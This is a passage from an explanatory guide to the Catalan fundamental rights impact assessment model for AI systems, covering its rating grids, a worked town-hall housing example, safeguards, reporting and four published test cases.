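| Medium | Harm may occur | It could affect some of them | Significant harm | People get over it with some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear, stress or a minor ailment |
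| High | Harm is likely | It could affect most of them | Serious harm | People get over it only with serious difficulty, such as financial loss, damaged property or worse health |
| Very high | Harm is very likely | It could affect nearly all of them | Serious or even irreversible harm | People can't get over it, as with lasting illness or death |

None of the scales has a zero level. The model follows general risk theory in assuming that some risk always remains, so any right the team rates gets a rating of at least "low".

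To judge likelihood, the team looks at what happened with comparable systems and works through scenarios or simulations. The same methods help with severity, but gravity depends more on legal analysis. Lawyers usually consider how important the harmed interest is, what the consequences are and how long they last. The team should also consider whether the people affected are vulnerable or depend on the service. For example, wrongly refusing a housing application is graver for a family sleeping in a car than for one that wants a larger flat.

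To rate effort, the team should ask who would notice the mistake, how soon, and what the person would have to do to put it right. The company with the staffing tool was right to rate effort high. It could correct a wrong suitability score, but it might not discover the mistake until someone else had the job.

A low effort rating is still possible despite Article 7 of the AI Act, under which harm to fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse, because that article covers adding new uses to Annex III, not FRIAs. Mantelero finds the rule too rigid even there. He gives the example of a companion robot that uses discriminatory language in a classroom, where the teacher can step in and correct it.

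Gravity and effort overlap at the top of their scales. Irreversible harm counts as very high gravity, and people also can't overcome it, so a permanent injury raises both ratings. Mantelero criticises another method for including a harm's duration in its gravity scale, but the Catalan scale also does this to some extent.

The model has no separate rating for how long the exposure lasts, although some other methods have one. Mantelero argues the duration is too hard to estimate. If a system scores people for social aid, for example, the effect on their health depends on whether they lose a consultation or an operation, and whether they are young or old.

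### Who counts towards exposure

Exposure is measured as a share of the people subject to the system, not of the whole population. If a government uses AI to allocate aid to families with three or more children, only those families count. For the town hall that ranks applicants for social housing, the relevant group is the people behind the 900 applications. A fault that could affect any of them has very high exposure, even if they make up only 5% of the town.

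Counting only the number of people affected would be misleading. Mantelero imagines a national health system whose AI discriminates against people with a rare disease that only 5,000 people have. The Alan Turing Institute's method would put this case in its lowest band, 1 to 10,000 people, even though the fault could affect everyone with the disease.

Here Mantelero measures exposure within the group that suffers the discrimination, but in another example he seems to use a wider group. A facial recognition system trained mainly on white faces is less accurate for other people, and he treats exposure as limited because the fault doesn't affect everyone who interacts with the system. The test teams also differed. The cancer team rated exposure to discrimination very high because it could affect everyone in the relevant ethnic groups, while the ATENEA team rated it medium because only a limited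 number of people would have speech or language problems.

This choice can change the result considerably. Suppose 90 of the town hall's 900 applications come from recent arrivals, and the system may put all of them last. Exposure is low as a share of all applications, and combined with medium probability it gives low likelihood. Exposure is very high as a share of recent arrivals, and the same probability then gives high likelihood. Measuring discrimination within the disadvantaged group makes more sense, because otherwise the smaller a minority is, the less its treatment counts. The team should name the group it chose, and state its size, next to the rating.

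Strictly speaking, people shut out of a system are not subject to it. But when the ATENEA team rated access to services, it included people the project had not yet reached for lack of public resources or information. The town hall could do the same for people who can't manage the online form. Its team can define the group in Section A and use it for every rating.

### The three lookups

The assessor looks up pairs of ratings in three grids, or lets EinaFRIA do it, so no arithmetic is needed. In the published grids, each cell contains only the two ratings, such as "L/M", and its colour shows the result. A text-only copy therefore loses the results, but the ratings from the four test cases confirm many of them, and the tables below include only those. A dash means that no published rating covers the pair, and "disputed" means that the teams got different results from the same pair.

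Probability and exposure give likelihood:

| Probability | Low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure | Very high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | Low | – | Disputed |
| Medium | Low | Medium | – | High |
| High | Medium | Medium | – | Very high |
| Very high | – | – | – | – |

Gravity and effort give severity:

| Gravity | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Very high effort |
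|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | – | – |
| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | – |
| High | Medium | Medium | – | – |
| Very high | Medium | High | Very high | – |

Likelihood and severity give overall impact:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Very high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | Disputed | – | – |
| Medium | Disputed | Medium | High | High |
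| High | Medium | Disputed | High | Very high |
| Very high | Medium | – | Very high | Very high |

Most of the gaps exist because no team rated probability very high, exposure high or effort very high. In the teams' assessments, combining two equal levels always gave that same level, so the missing equal pairs probably do too.

Anyone checking a report by hand needs all three grids, because a high and a medium rating can combine differently depending on the grid. High gravity with medium effort gives medium severity, but medium likelihood with high severity gives high overall impact.

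The disputed pairs are harder to explain. Mantelero and colleagues let the teams write as much or as little as they liked but say that the grids were the same in every case. The differences must therefore be mistakes, either by the teams or in the translation. They concern four pairs:

- Low probability with very high exposure gave medium likelihood in the staffing and cancer cases but low in ATENEA.
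- Low likelihood with medium severity gave low overall impact in the staffing case but medium in ATENEA.
- Medium likelihood with low severity gave low overall impact in the staffing and university cases but medium in the cancer case.
- High likelihood with medium severity gave medium overall impact in the university case but high in ATENEA and the cancer case.

Some of these mistakes had no effect on the final level. In ATENEA's rating for the right to health, for example, medium likelihood would have given the same medium overall impact. But a mistake did affect the final level for data protection. The university and ATENEA teams both found high likelihood and medium severity, but one reported a medium overall impact and the other a high one.

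A program should at least treat the same pair the same way every time, so entering a missing or disputed pair in a trial project should show how EinaFRIA handles it.

### A worked example

One of the rights at stake in the town hall's system is the right to social and housing assistance (Article 34 of the Charter). Suppose the team is worried that the system will misread a family's income or household size and put an urgent case too far down the list. It might rate this harm as follows:

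- Probability is medium. Applicants type in their own figures, so errors may occur, but staff check some of them.
- Exposure is very high, because the system scores every application.
- Gravity is very high, because a family with nowhere to live could lose its chance of a home.
- Effort is medium. The town hall waits a month before it allocates any flats, so a family that complains in time can regain its place, though with some paperwork and stress.

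Medium probability and very high exposure give high likelihood. Very high gravity and medium effort give high severity. The overall impact on this right is therefore high.

If the town hall drops the one-month wait and allocates flats as soon as the ranking is ready, another family will have the flat by the time a complaint succeeds, and the applicants must pay for temporary accommodation until the next vacancy. Even with the same software, effort rises to high, which raises severity and overall impact to very high.

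Alternatively, the town hall could keep the wait and check most applicants' figures against tax records, so that the fault could affect only some of them. This lowers both exposure and likelihood to medium, but the overall impact stays high.

| | First version | No waiting period | Figures checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Exposure | Very high | Very high | Medium |
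| **Likelihood** | High | High | Medium |
| Gravity | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Effort | Medium | High | Medium |
| **Severity** | High | Very high | High |
| **Overall impact** | High | Very high | High |

The checks are still worthwhile because they protect many families. A manager who reads only the overall level would see no benefit from them, so the report should also show the four ratings. Using the system for fewer applications wouldn't lower exposure, because the group of people subject to it would shrink too.

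### Why there are four levels

Risk grids come in many sizes, including three by three, five by five and six by four. Mantelero prefers four by four mainly because it discourages people from choosing an average level. A scale with three or five levels has a middle level, which is a comfortable choice for an unsure assessor. With four levels, the assessor has to decide whether the harm belongs in the lower or upper half.

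The four-level scale also has two levels for high and very high risks, the AI Act's main concern. Some scales divide the lower end more finely, such as one Mantelero cites with six levels of probability, including "impossible", "improbable" and "remote". These distinctions matter little if the aim is to find serious risks.

Removing the middle option only partly solves the problem, because "medium" still sounds like a safe answer even though it is now the second-lowest level. Of the 15 entries in the four test teams' rating tables, eight came out as medium overall before any new safeguards. These ratings may be accurate, and the grids also turn several mixed pairs into medium. But a team that chooses medium for everything should go back to the definitions and ask what would make each rating low or high.

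### Why there is no total

The method doesn't combine the levels for each right into a score for the whole system, so a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression don't average out to "medium". Mantelero and colleagues explain that the law treats each right independently, so a small effect on one can't make up for a large effect on another. For example, excellent data protection doesn't make a discriminatory credit scoring system acceptable. Some other methods add up points across topics, which can hide a large effect on one right.

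Rights can still conflict, and the law uses a balancing test to decide whether one interest should prevail over another in the particular case. The team applies this test only after rating each right. The university team, for instance, accepted some impact on privacy because of the benefits for education. Balancing can make a high impact acceptable, but it doesn't lower the impact level, so readers can see what the organisation accepted.

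Mantelero suggests a radial graph for an overview, with a line for each right running out from the centre. A manager can then quickly see which rights need attention, whereas an average would hide the worst result.

Rating each right separately can hide several moderate harms that fall on the same people. A recently arrived family could lose points for short residence, have trouble with the online form and get no clear explanation of the result. The team might rate each harm as medium under a different right, and the ratings wouldn't show that all three affect the same family. Adding up the levels wouldn't show this either, because a total doesn't identify who bears the harm. The team needs to check the whole list for each affected group and describe in words any harms that accumulate.

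### Different risks with the same label

The four levels are ordered labels. High is above medium, but the method doesn't define by how much, so averaging the two would be meaningless. Mantelero contrasts this with temperature, which a sensor can measure. No similar device can measure how much a credit scoring system discriminates against a group.

The grids reduce the 256 possible combinations of the four ratings to four levels, so very different harms can get the same label. For example, medium severity covers at least five pairs of gravity and effort, including a very grave harm that people can overcome easily and a significant one that takes some effort to overcome.

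Risk researchers have criticised grids like these for years. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that a grid can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

The likelihood grid can produce this error if the levels stand for percentages. The Catalan model sets no percentages, but suppose the town hall divided both scales into quarters, so that low meant up to 25% and medium meant 25% to 50%. One fault has a 24% chance of occurring and would affect 49% of the 900 applications if it did, so the expected number affected is about 106. Another has a 26% chance and would affect 26% of them, so the expected number is about 61. On the grid, the first fault has a low likelihood and the second a medium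 one, although the first would do more harm on average.

Cox found that grids can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more frequent risks tend to be less severe. This pattern may well be common in AI systems. For example, a voice assistant like ATENEA may often mishear a request for bus times but rarely fail during an emergency call. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives further examples of illogical rankings, both invented and from practice. Its authors are developing a quantitative tool as an alternative.

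These criticisms apply only partly to a FRIA. Cox compares the grid's ratings with the true numerical size of each risk, but there is no agreed unit for the gravity of discrimination or the loss of privacy, so it is hard to say that the grid has ranked two such harms in the wrong order. Exposure, however, is a share of a countable group, and a team can sometimes estimate probability from a system's error rate. When the team has such figures, it should write them next to the labels, because "49% of applications" is more precise than "medium".

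Cox's criticism is more of a problem for how organisations use the results. Mantelero and colleagues want teams to compare the levels for different rights to decide which risks to tackle first, but Cox argues that the categories in a risk grid are not a sound basis for allocating resources. The levels are still useful for a rough first sorting, since few people would tackle a low impact before a very high one. But when two rights have the same or adjacent levels, the team should prioritise by reading the descriptions of the harm.

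### Whether two teams would agree

Cox also points out that people have to interpret the categories, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* tested this at a large European airline. Ten accident investigators assessed 12 real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. In a related study of 14 experienced pilots, the researchers found only four whom they could reliably use as experts.

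All these people worked in a single field with a long tradition of studying accidents. A FRIA team usually has to judge harms that haven't happened yet, to rights that some of its members know little about, so FRIA teams are unlikely to agree more closely than they did. A limited search found no study in which separate teams rated the same AI system for a FRIA, though one may exist. The Catalan test cases don't show how closely separate teams would agree, because the experts discussed each case together and published only one set of ratings.

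The wording of the scales leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Medium probability means that harm "may occur", which is true of almost any harm on the list. People's values and experience also affect their ratings, especially for gravity. Someone who has lived in temporary accommodation may consider a three-month delay much more serious than a lawyer would.

A team can check whether its members agree, with little extra work, if each member rates the rights alone before the meeting. In the housing example, the lawyer might rate effort medium because applicants have a right to complain, while the social worker rates it high because complaints usually take four months. The choice between these ratings determines whether the overall impact is high or very high. By comparing reasons, the lawyer also learns how long complaints usually take. The team can then settle on a rating and record in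 the report that its members disagreed and why.

### Why rate the risks at all

An assessment without ratings would depend just as much on judgement. A team that writes "the risk to applicants is limited" has judged how probable and how serious the harm is, but readers can't see those judgements. With four separate ratings, a reader can accept three and challenge the fourth. The ATENEA team, for example, rated the effort needed to overcome a failure in access to social assistance as low, because users have other ways to reach the service and a contact person who follows their situation. A social worker who knows that these contact people are overworked could dispute that rating alone.

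Organisations can also use ratings to compare versions of a system. Mantelero gives the example of developers who change a credit scoring algorithm and want to know whether its impact on non-discrimination has changed. According to Mantelero and colleagues, an organisation can show that it has dealt with a risk only if it rates the risk before and after taking measures.

These advantages depend on the reasons given for the ratings, because a row of four labels alone would be nearly impossible to challenge. Even Cox advises people to use risk grids with caution and explain carefully the judgements they contain, rather than reject them altogether. The Catalan rating table has a column for describing the harm, and the test teams gave a reason for almost every rating.

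The grids also contain judgements, which are explained less well. Mantelero criticises other methods for not justifying how their grids assign levels, and he wants experts to adapt the grid to each case and record their choices. The Catalan model gives a reason for having four levels, but not for the result it assigns to each pair of ratings. A program that applies the same grids to every system is more consistent, but it can't adapt them to the case. APDCAT could make the results easier to check by publishing the three grids in words, with a short explanation of the cells where the two ratings differ.

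## Reducing the risks and writing the report

Once each right has an overall impact, the team looks for ways to lower it. For each right, it:

1. lists safeguards that could reduce the harm;
2. notes which of the four ratings each safeguard should lower;
3. rates the right again on all four indicators, assuming that the safeguards are in place;
4. looks up the new likelihood, severity and overall impact in the same grids.

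The last of these levels is the residual impact. Rijo reports that EinaFRIA recalculates it for the user. The Catalan template has no column for the second step, but if a team skips that step, readers can't see why the level fell, which makes the result hard to check.

The second rating is harder than the first because it concerns a version of the system that nobody has used yet. Mantelero and colleagues want teams to judge each safeguard by working through scenarios in the actual setting. The university team found this one of the most demanding parts of its assessment. Many organisations will also lack experience. FRA (2025) reported that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights.

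### Choosing safeguards

In the housing example, the impact on the right to social and housing assistance was high because the system could put an urgent case too far down the list. The town hall might plan one safeguard for each rating:

| Rating | Safeguard | Before and after | Evidence | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | A clearer form that warns applicants when a figure looks wrong, so that they make fewer mistakes | Medium, still medium | None yet | Web editor, 10 January 2028 |
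| Exposure | Checks against tax records, so that a mistake can affect only applicants without a matching record | Very high to medium | A trial matched 620 of the 900 applications | Head of housing, 1 February 2028 |
| Gravity | Emergency flats outside the ranking, so that a wrongly ranked family still has somewhere to live | Very high to high | The council has reserved eight flats, and five families needed one last year | Housing councillor, 15 January 2028 |
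| Effort | An officer who can correct a mistake by phone and restore the family's place | Medium to low | Staff resolved 19 of 20 trial complaints within a week | Complaints officer, 1 February 2028 |

Likelihood and severity both fall to medium, so the residual impact is medium. The team expects the new form to help but has no figures to prove it, so it leaves probability unchanged.

Adding either the emergency flats or the phone corrections to the tax checks lowers the overall impact to medium, and adding both doesn't lower it further. The town hall should still keep both, because the impact would then stay medium if one of them failed. The tax checks have no such backup. Without them, likelihood returns to high. High likelihood with medium severity is one of the disputed pairs, so the overall impact could be high again. A reviewer should therefore examine the evidence for the tax checks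 most closely.

The first two safeguards prevent harm, while the other two limit it. Mantelero points out that lowering severity means accepting that some harm will remain. If the town hall relied only on emergency flats and phone corrections, the system would misplace just as many families as before. It makes sense to look first for ways to prevent harm, then plan for the cases that get through. Remedies after the event, such as compensation, come last because they help only people already harmed.

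One mistake teams can make at this stage is to count a control twice. For example, the first effort rating already takes into account the one-month wait before the town hall allocates flats, so teams can't use that wait again to justify a lower second rating.

Another is to lower exposure by shutting people out. The ATENEA team partly did this when it limited who could use its voice assistant. The limit protects people with speech difficulties from misunderstandings but leaves them without the service. The town hall could avoid the problem by having staff read the applications of people the system handles badly, as long as those applicants don't wait longer than everyone else.

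Teams should also be careful about relying on human oversight to lower a risk rating, because they can claim this for almost any risk. An officer who sees the score before opening the file may just follow it. The town hall could hide the score until the officer has read the application, then count how often the officer disagrees with it. If officers agree with the score on all of the first 200 files, either the system is extremely good or they aren't really checking its scores.

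A safeguard for one right can harm another. The tax checks protect families' access to housing, but they also give the town hall more information about every applicant's finances. The team should therefore rate the risk to data protection again, even if it was low the first time.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

Mantelero and colleagues expect an organisation using the Catalan model to repeat the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't say what level is acceptable. Two town halls could therefore both find a medium residual impact and make opposite decisions.

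This freedom is reasonable because the same level can stand for very different harms. But an organisation that has already paid for a system will be tempted to find any result acceptable. It can guard against this by deciding, before the first rating, who must approve each level. The town hall might let the head of housing accept a medium impact, require the full council to approve a high one, and rule out launching with a very high one.

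The decision-maker may find that a limit on a right is legally justified. Sometimes the law requires the feature that causes the impact. In that case, Mantelero and colleagues treat the risk as acceptable to the extent that the system does what the law requires. For example, if housing law obliges the town hall to verify incomes, that justifies asking for payslips, but not giving them to the supplier to train its next model.

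In other cases, a competing right or interest may carry more weight, and the organisation has to apply the balancing test. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. The town hall could argue that the tax checks limit applicants' right to data protection but help families who urgently need housing assistance to get it. This is a stronger argument than one about saving staff time, because it concerns the rights of other applicants.

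The tax checks also show why the team has to rate the impact on each right before doing this balancing. Suppose the team weighed the interests first, decided that helping families in urgent need matters more than financial privacy, and rated the impact on data protection low for that reason. The team would then have little reason to look for a less intrusive check. If it rates the intrusion by itself, it might find a medium impact and ask how to reduce it. The tax office could perhaps confirm whether the stated income is correct without sending the full tax return. The town hall would then have to justify only the remaining intrusion.

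Keeping the two steps separate also helps when circumstances change. If the waiting list shrinks from 900 applications to 50, staff can read them all within days, and the argument for the checks becomes much weaker. The town hall can repeat the balancing test with the original rating, because its earlier reasons for accepting the intrusion did not affect that rating.

Before approving the system, the decision-maker should return to Mantelero's question of whether the organisation needs AI at all. A fair comparison includes the harms of working without it, since staff currently take five months to read the applications and a family in an emergency may wait all that time. But a short questionnaire that picks out emergencies might solve most of the problem without scoring anyone. The team can rate that option on the same four indicators and compare the results.

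### What the report should contain

EinaFRIA exports the report in two formats, PDF and Word. The PDF is the better record of what the decision-maker approved, while the Word version is easier to edit and comment on. Anyone who corrects the Word copy should make the same correction in the program so that the report and the saved project still match.

The program also saves projects in its own file format. Users can adapt APDCAT's example file, so a team can presumably reopen its own file for the next round. The team should save each approved version under a separate name, because otherwise the new ratings may overwrite the old ones.

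Mantelero wants the report to give the impact levels, any factors that exclude a risk from further treatment, the measures taken, and evidence that those measures work. The Catalan template makes the evidence easy to forget because its safeguards table has columns for the right, likelihood, severity, overall impact and measures, but none for evidence, owner or deadline. The residual table contains only the new likelihood, severity and overall impact, so the four ratings behind them go unrecorded unless the team adds them.

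A reviewer should be able to find:

- a reason beside every rating, including the group the team used to measure exposure;
- the rating each safeguard is meant to lower, with evidence for every reduction the team claims;
- a named person responsible for each safeguard, and the date by which it must work;
- the person who accepted the remaining impact on each right, and the grounds for doing so;
- the date of the next review, and the events that would bring it forward.

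The system owner the user names in step 1 may not control every safeguard. At the town hall, for instance, the head of housing can't reserve flats without the council. A named owner also needs the authority to stop the system if the safeguard fails.

Even modest evidence, such as a trial on old applications, a signed agreement with the tax office or a month of complaint records, would be more useful to a reviewer than "the supplier has confirmed that the model is fair". If there is no evidence yet, the team should say how it will get some and leave the rating unchanged until then.

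The reviewer should be someone who didn't do the assessment. Mantelero's advice for EU-funded researchers contains one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the people who review their projects. According to Rijo, under the reviewers' checklist, ethics panels should request an assessment if a proposal lacks one. A small organisation could do something similar by swapping reports with a neighbouring organisation.

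The university team noted that publishing the report isn't compulsory but recommended a public summary for transparency and trust. The town hall's summary could be two pages explaining what the system does, which harms remain and how to complain. Notifying the authority is separate and requires the European Commission's official template.

### Repeating the assessment

Mantelero and colleagues see a FRIA as a design tool rather than a final inspection. Before launch, a team can test several designs, rate each one and keep the most suitable. The university team, for example, decided during its assessment not to show students their predicted risk of dropping out, because seeing it might cause them stress or anxiety. Such a change is much cheaper while the screens are still drawings than after staff have trained on the finished product.

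The number of rounds depends on the residual impact. If the town hall's first set of safeguards left the impact high, the team would choose more safeguards or change the system, then rate the impact again. If several rounds make no difference, the problem may be the basic idea of the system, and the team should say so.

After launch, the organisation monitors both the system and the safeguards. The town hall can now compare the residual rating, which was a forecast, with what happens. It could count the mistakes that officers correct, measure how long each correction takes, and check whether recent arrivals need corrections more often than other applicants. If most applications contain a mistake, the probability rating of "medium" was too low.

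A new assessment is due when something changes that could affect the impact on people's rights. Mantelero and colleagues mention technological changes, social changes and changes in the context of use, any of which may also bring in rights that the first assessment left out. For the town hall, these might be:

- a new version of the supplier's model, even if the screens look the same;
- a rule that lets the housing department remove low-scoring families from the list, when it previously only put them lower;
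- the closure of a local factory, which brings in hundreds of applicants whose last tax return no longer reflects their income.

In the last case the software hasn't been altered, so the IT department has no reason to report a change. Someone who works with the applicants should therefore share responsibility for spotting changes. The deployer must by law update an outdated assessment, but it can't do that if nobody has noticed the change.

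A safeguard can also stop working by itself. If the officer who corrects mistakes by phone leaves and the town hall doesn't replace her, the effort needed to get a mistake corrected goes back up.

### Signs of a weak assessment

A reader should be suspicious when every residual level falls to low. Three of the four test cases have a residual table, and only one of the 12 rights in those tables ended at low. In the fourth case, the company with the staffing tool rated all three of its entries low before adding any safeguards, and explained that it already had extensive controls. Uniformly low levels can therefore be right, but the report should describe controls strong enough to account for them.

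Safeguards without dates are another bad sign. If the assessment lists "We will train staff" as a safeguard, the residual rating is too low until the training has taken place. If the system starts in March and the training is in October, applicants face the original level of risk for seven months. The organisation should delay the launch until the safeguards work, or have the decision-maker accept the higher risk until then.

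The third warning sign is a rating that drops for no stated reason. The cancer and ATENEA teams usually explained which rating had fallen and why, while the university team gave only the new levels. A reviewer who finds an unexplained drop should ask the team to explain it. If the team has no good answer, the reviewer should restore the first rating and look up the result again.

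## What the test cases showed

The Catalan model's four published test cases are the best evidence of how it works in practice. The university case has the clearest record of an assessment changing a design.

### Predicting which students will drop out

The university wanted to find struggling students early enough for a tutor to help them. Its platform first groups new students using information from their schools and enrolment forms. It then updates its predictions with their results and personal circumstances, such as whether they have a job or a scholarship. The algorithm learns from the records of earlier students who finished or left. The team considered adding health data about disabilities and special educational needs but decided against it.

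In the original design, a dashboard showed each student's risk of dropping out as a colour. Green meant a risk below 20%, yellow between 20% and 60%, and red above 50%. The last two bands overlap, so a student with a 55% risk could be yellow or red. The overlap may be an error in the document or its translation.

Mantelero and colleagues record three changes that the team made while discussing the case:

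- Only tutors see individual predictions, because they are the ones who advise students.
- Teachers see only totals for their classes, so that they don't unconsciously stigmatise the few students with poor results.
- Students don't see their own risk, because a red mark could cause them stress or anxiety.

The team also noticed that the system had no information about events such as the death of a close relative. They recommended looking at each student's situation individually and considering whether to add such information to the model. Adding it might make the predictions more accurate, but the university would have to collect more sensitive data.

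The table shows the team's ratings, with an arrow between the levels before and after safeguards. The team didn't publish new ratings for probability, exposure, gravity or effort, so those columns show only the first rating.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | High | Low | Medium → medium | Medium | Medium | Medium → low | Medium → low |
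| Private and family life | High | Very high | Very high → high | Low | Low | Low → low | Medium → medium |
| Data protection | Medium | Very high | High → medium | Medium | Medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |
| Non-discrimination | Medium | Very high | High → medium | Medium | Medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |

Likelihood or severity fell for every right, but the overall impact fell only for dignity. The team expected harm to the other three rights to become less likely, but not by enough to lower their overall impact.

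The overall level also hides differences between the rights. Privacy and data protection both started at medium. The harm to privacy was very likely but minor. The university already held most of the information in separate places, and combining it gave students less control over it. The harm to data protection was an inaccurate profile, which was less likely but more serious. To protect privacy, the university should limit who can see the combined information. To prevent inaccurate profiles, it should compare its predictions with what students go on to do.

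The team's only safeguard for data protection was to limit access, giving tutors full information and teachers only totals. This reduces the number of people who could act on a wrong profile but doesn't make the profile more accurate. The team may have had a good reason for lowering the likelihood from high to medium, but a reader can't tell what it was without the new probability and exposure ratings.

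Even the number of rights that improved is uncertain, because this table contains two of the disputed pairs. If high likelihood with medium severity gives a high overall impact, data protection and non-discrimination improved too. If medium likelihood with low severity gives a medium overall impact, dignity didn't improve. The safeguards therefore improved the overall level for zero to three rights, depending on which readings are correct. The likelihood and severity levels are the same under every reading, so they are a better measure of what the safeguards achieved.

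### Whether the system affected the right to education

The team left out the right to education because the system didn't restrict access to it. But APDCAT's director, Meritxell Borràs, told Ara in November 2025 that the traffic-light display had created "a psychological bias" that discouraged both teachers and students, and that "the right to education was affected".

The two accounts may describe different versions of the system. Borràs was talking about the coloured display, which the team removed for students and teachers. But the team's reason for excluding education would have applied equally to the original design, since a red mark doesn't stop anyone from enrolling.

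Borràs has the better argument. Article 14 of the Charter guarantees a right to education as well as access to vocational training, and a student who gives up after seeing a red mark loses out on education even though the course is still open to them. The written assessment is also inconsistent with its own narrow reading of the right. In it, some impact on privacy is justified by the platform's benefits to the right to education, which are better learning and support rather than easier access. If better support counts as a benefit to this right, discouragement should count as a harm to it.

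It is less clear whether anyone was discouraged. Ara's report suggests that this happened, but the written case presents stress and stigma as effects the team wanted to avoid and doesn't mention a trial with students. If there was a trial, APDCAT should publish the results, because they would be some of the most useful evidence in the project.

Leaving out education probably made little difference to the display, which the team removed anyway to protect students' mental health. It may have mattered more for tutors, who still see the individual predictions and might put less effort into helping a student they expect to leave. A separate entry for education could have led the team to check whether students marked as high risk receive more help than before, or less.

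### Ranking employees for vacancies

The company's tool uses four machine-learning models to estimate how well each employee would suit a vacancy. It draws on the employee's grade, duties, productivity and records of quality and compliance, and on the size and type of the workplace with the vacancy. The company wanted to save its human resources staff time, make selection more objective and find suitable employees who hadn't applied. Human resources staff still choose whom to appoint.

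The team named four rights but rated non-discrimination and gender equality together, so the table has three entries:

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Low | Very high | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Non-discrimination and gender equality | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
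| Workers' right to information and consultation | Low | Very high | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The probabilities are low because the company already had controls in place, including 144 from the Spanish data protection agency's audit guide, and because its legal department helped create the tool. The assessment added only one safeguard, which was to train human resources staff not to rely too much on the scores. The team didn't rate the rights again afterwards.

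The three low overall levels are less certain than they look, because they all come from disputed pairs that another team read as medium. With those readings, the company would have reported three medium impacts.

The first ratings also assume that the existing controls work, so readers can't see how much the company depends on them. On discrimination, the team wrote that it had checked the system for bias and found none, but it published no results. Even one figure would have helped, such as women's share of the top 20 places compared with their share of qualified employees.

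The team rated the gravity as medium, arguing that specialists lead the selection and the tool only gives them extra information. That reasoning is also open to question, because the new training is necessary only if those specialists might follow the ranking too closely. Someone in 200th place could lose a fair chance because nobody reads that far down the list. The company could check for this by having staff assess a random sample of low-ranked employees without seeing their scores.

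### Predicting how patients respond to cancer treatment

The third system analyses medical images of patients with a particular cancer, which the document doesn't name. It predicts how each patient will respond to treatment, what side effects they will have and what their condition will be over the next five years. Doctors could use it to avoid giving patients more treatment than they need. The developers planned to train it on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and then test it at health centres in Asia, Africa and South America.

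The team rated three rights. The first two were:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Medium → medium | Medium → low | Medium → medium |
| Non-discrimination | Very high → medium | Very high → medium | Very high → medium |

The rated risk to non-discrimination fell further than any other in the four cases. The team was worried that medical images might differ between ethnic groups, so a system trained in Europe could be less accurate elsewhere. The team's only safeguard was to add training data from underrepresented groups. On that basis, it lowered both probability and effort by two levels, from high to low.

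More varied data should make the system fairer, but the team hadn't yet shown that it would make the problem unlikely. The medium rating is a target until the developers collect the data, retrain the system and compare its errors across the groups.

The lower effort rating is also based on the wrong kind of effort. The team rated effort high because developers might have to adjust or retrain the algorithm, whereas the Catalan scale is about how hard it would be for the people harmed to recover. Retraining may protect future patients, but it doesn't help someone who has already had the wrong treatment. The ATENEA team made the same mistake when it based its effort rating for discrimination on the work of adapting the voice assistant.

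Borràs told Ara that the system used data only from white patients, and that this led the project to expand to other continents. The written case says only that the data came from European health centres, and describes the tests outside Europe as the project's second phase. It is therefore unclear whether the assessment led to those tests or the developers had already planned them.

For the right to physical and mental health, the team split the rating into four scenarios. An error was more probable for patients outside Europe, and harder to overcome if follow-up care couldn't correct it. The table shows the overall impact in each scenario:

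| Patients | Follow-up can correct the error | Follow-up can't correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| In Europe | High → medium | Very high → high |
| Outside Europe | Very high → high | Very high → high |

These ratings are the most informative of the four cases. A single level for the right to health would have hidden the difference between a patient whose doctor can change the treatment in time and one for whom it is too late. The split also suggests introducing the system cautiously, starting with European patients whose follow-up can catch errors.

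The impact was still high in three of the four scenarios after safeguards. The document doesn't record whether anyone accepted this level, or why, even though the risk is to the health of people with cancer. The safeguards were to tell doctors about the tool's limits and the imaging equipment's error rate, and to distinguish fast-progressing disease from slower forms. A warning helps only if the doctor can tell which patients it applies to, so "the tool is less accurate for tumours under one centimetre" would be much more useful than "the tool may make mistakes".

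The team also had trouble deciding who should take part. It needed people who knew how to develop medical AI, but involving them could expose confidential information. A confidentiality agreement might solve this, though a small project may struggle to find an expert who doesn't work for a competitor.

### A voice assistant for older people

ATENEA is a buttonless, voice-controlled tablet for older people who live alone. They can use it to call relatives or the emergency services, book appointments with a doctor or social services, and get reminders to take their medicine. When it was assessed, ATENEA was a pilot project with public funding, and several town councils were taking part.

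The tablet listens constantly for a wake phrase, but this audio stays on the device. Once the user says the phrase, the conversation goes to the cloud, where the system processes it and stores it to train the algorithm. Users can identify themselves by voice or with a username and password.

The team listed six rights but rated only five, because access to services of general interest was missing from the rating tables.

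| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | High → low | Medium → medium | High → medium |
| Non-discrimination | Medium → low | Very high → medium | High → medium |
| Health care | Low → low | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |
| Social assistance | Low → low | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |
| Access to services of general economic interest | Medium → medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |

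For data protection, the main worry was unlawful processing of sensitive information about vulnerable users. The planned safeguards included banning profiling based on the services people use, having trained staff provide oversight, and publishing information about how the project obtained and processed its training data. Voice identification would also remain optional, a safeguard the team had already taken into account when it first rated gravity.

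The assistant could discriminate against people with speech difficulties, or people who don't speak Catalan or Spanish well, if it didn't understand them. The team planned to address this by training it to understand more of them. But the exposure rating also fell because the project would exclude some of these people.

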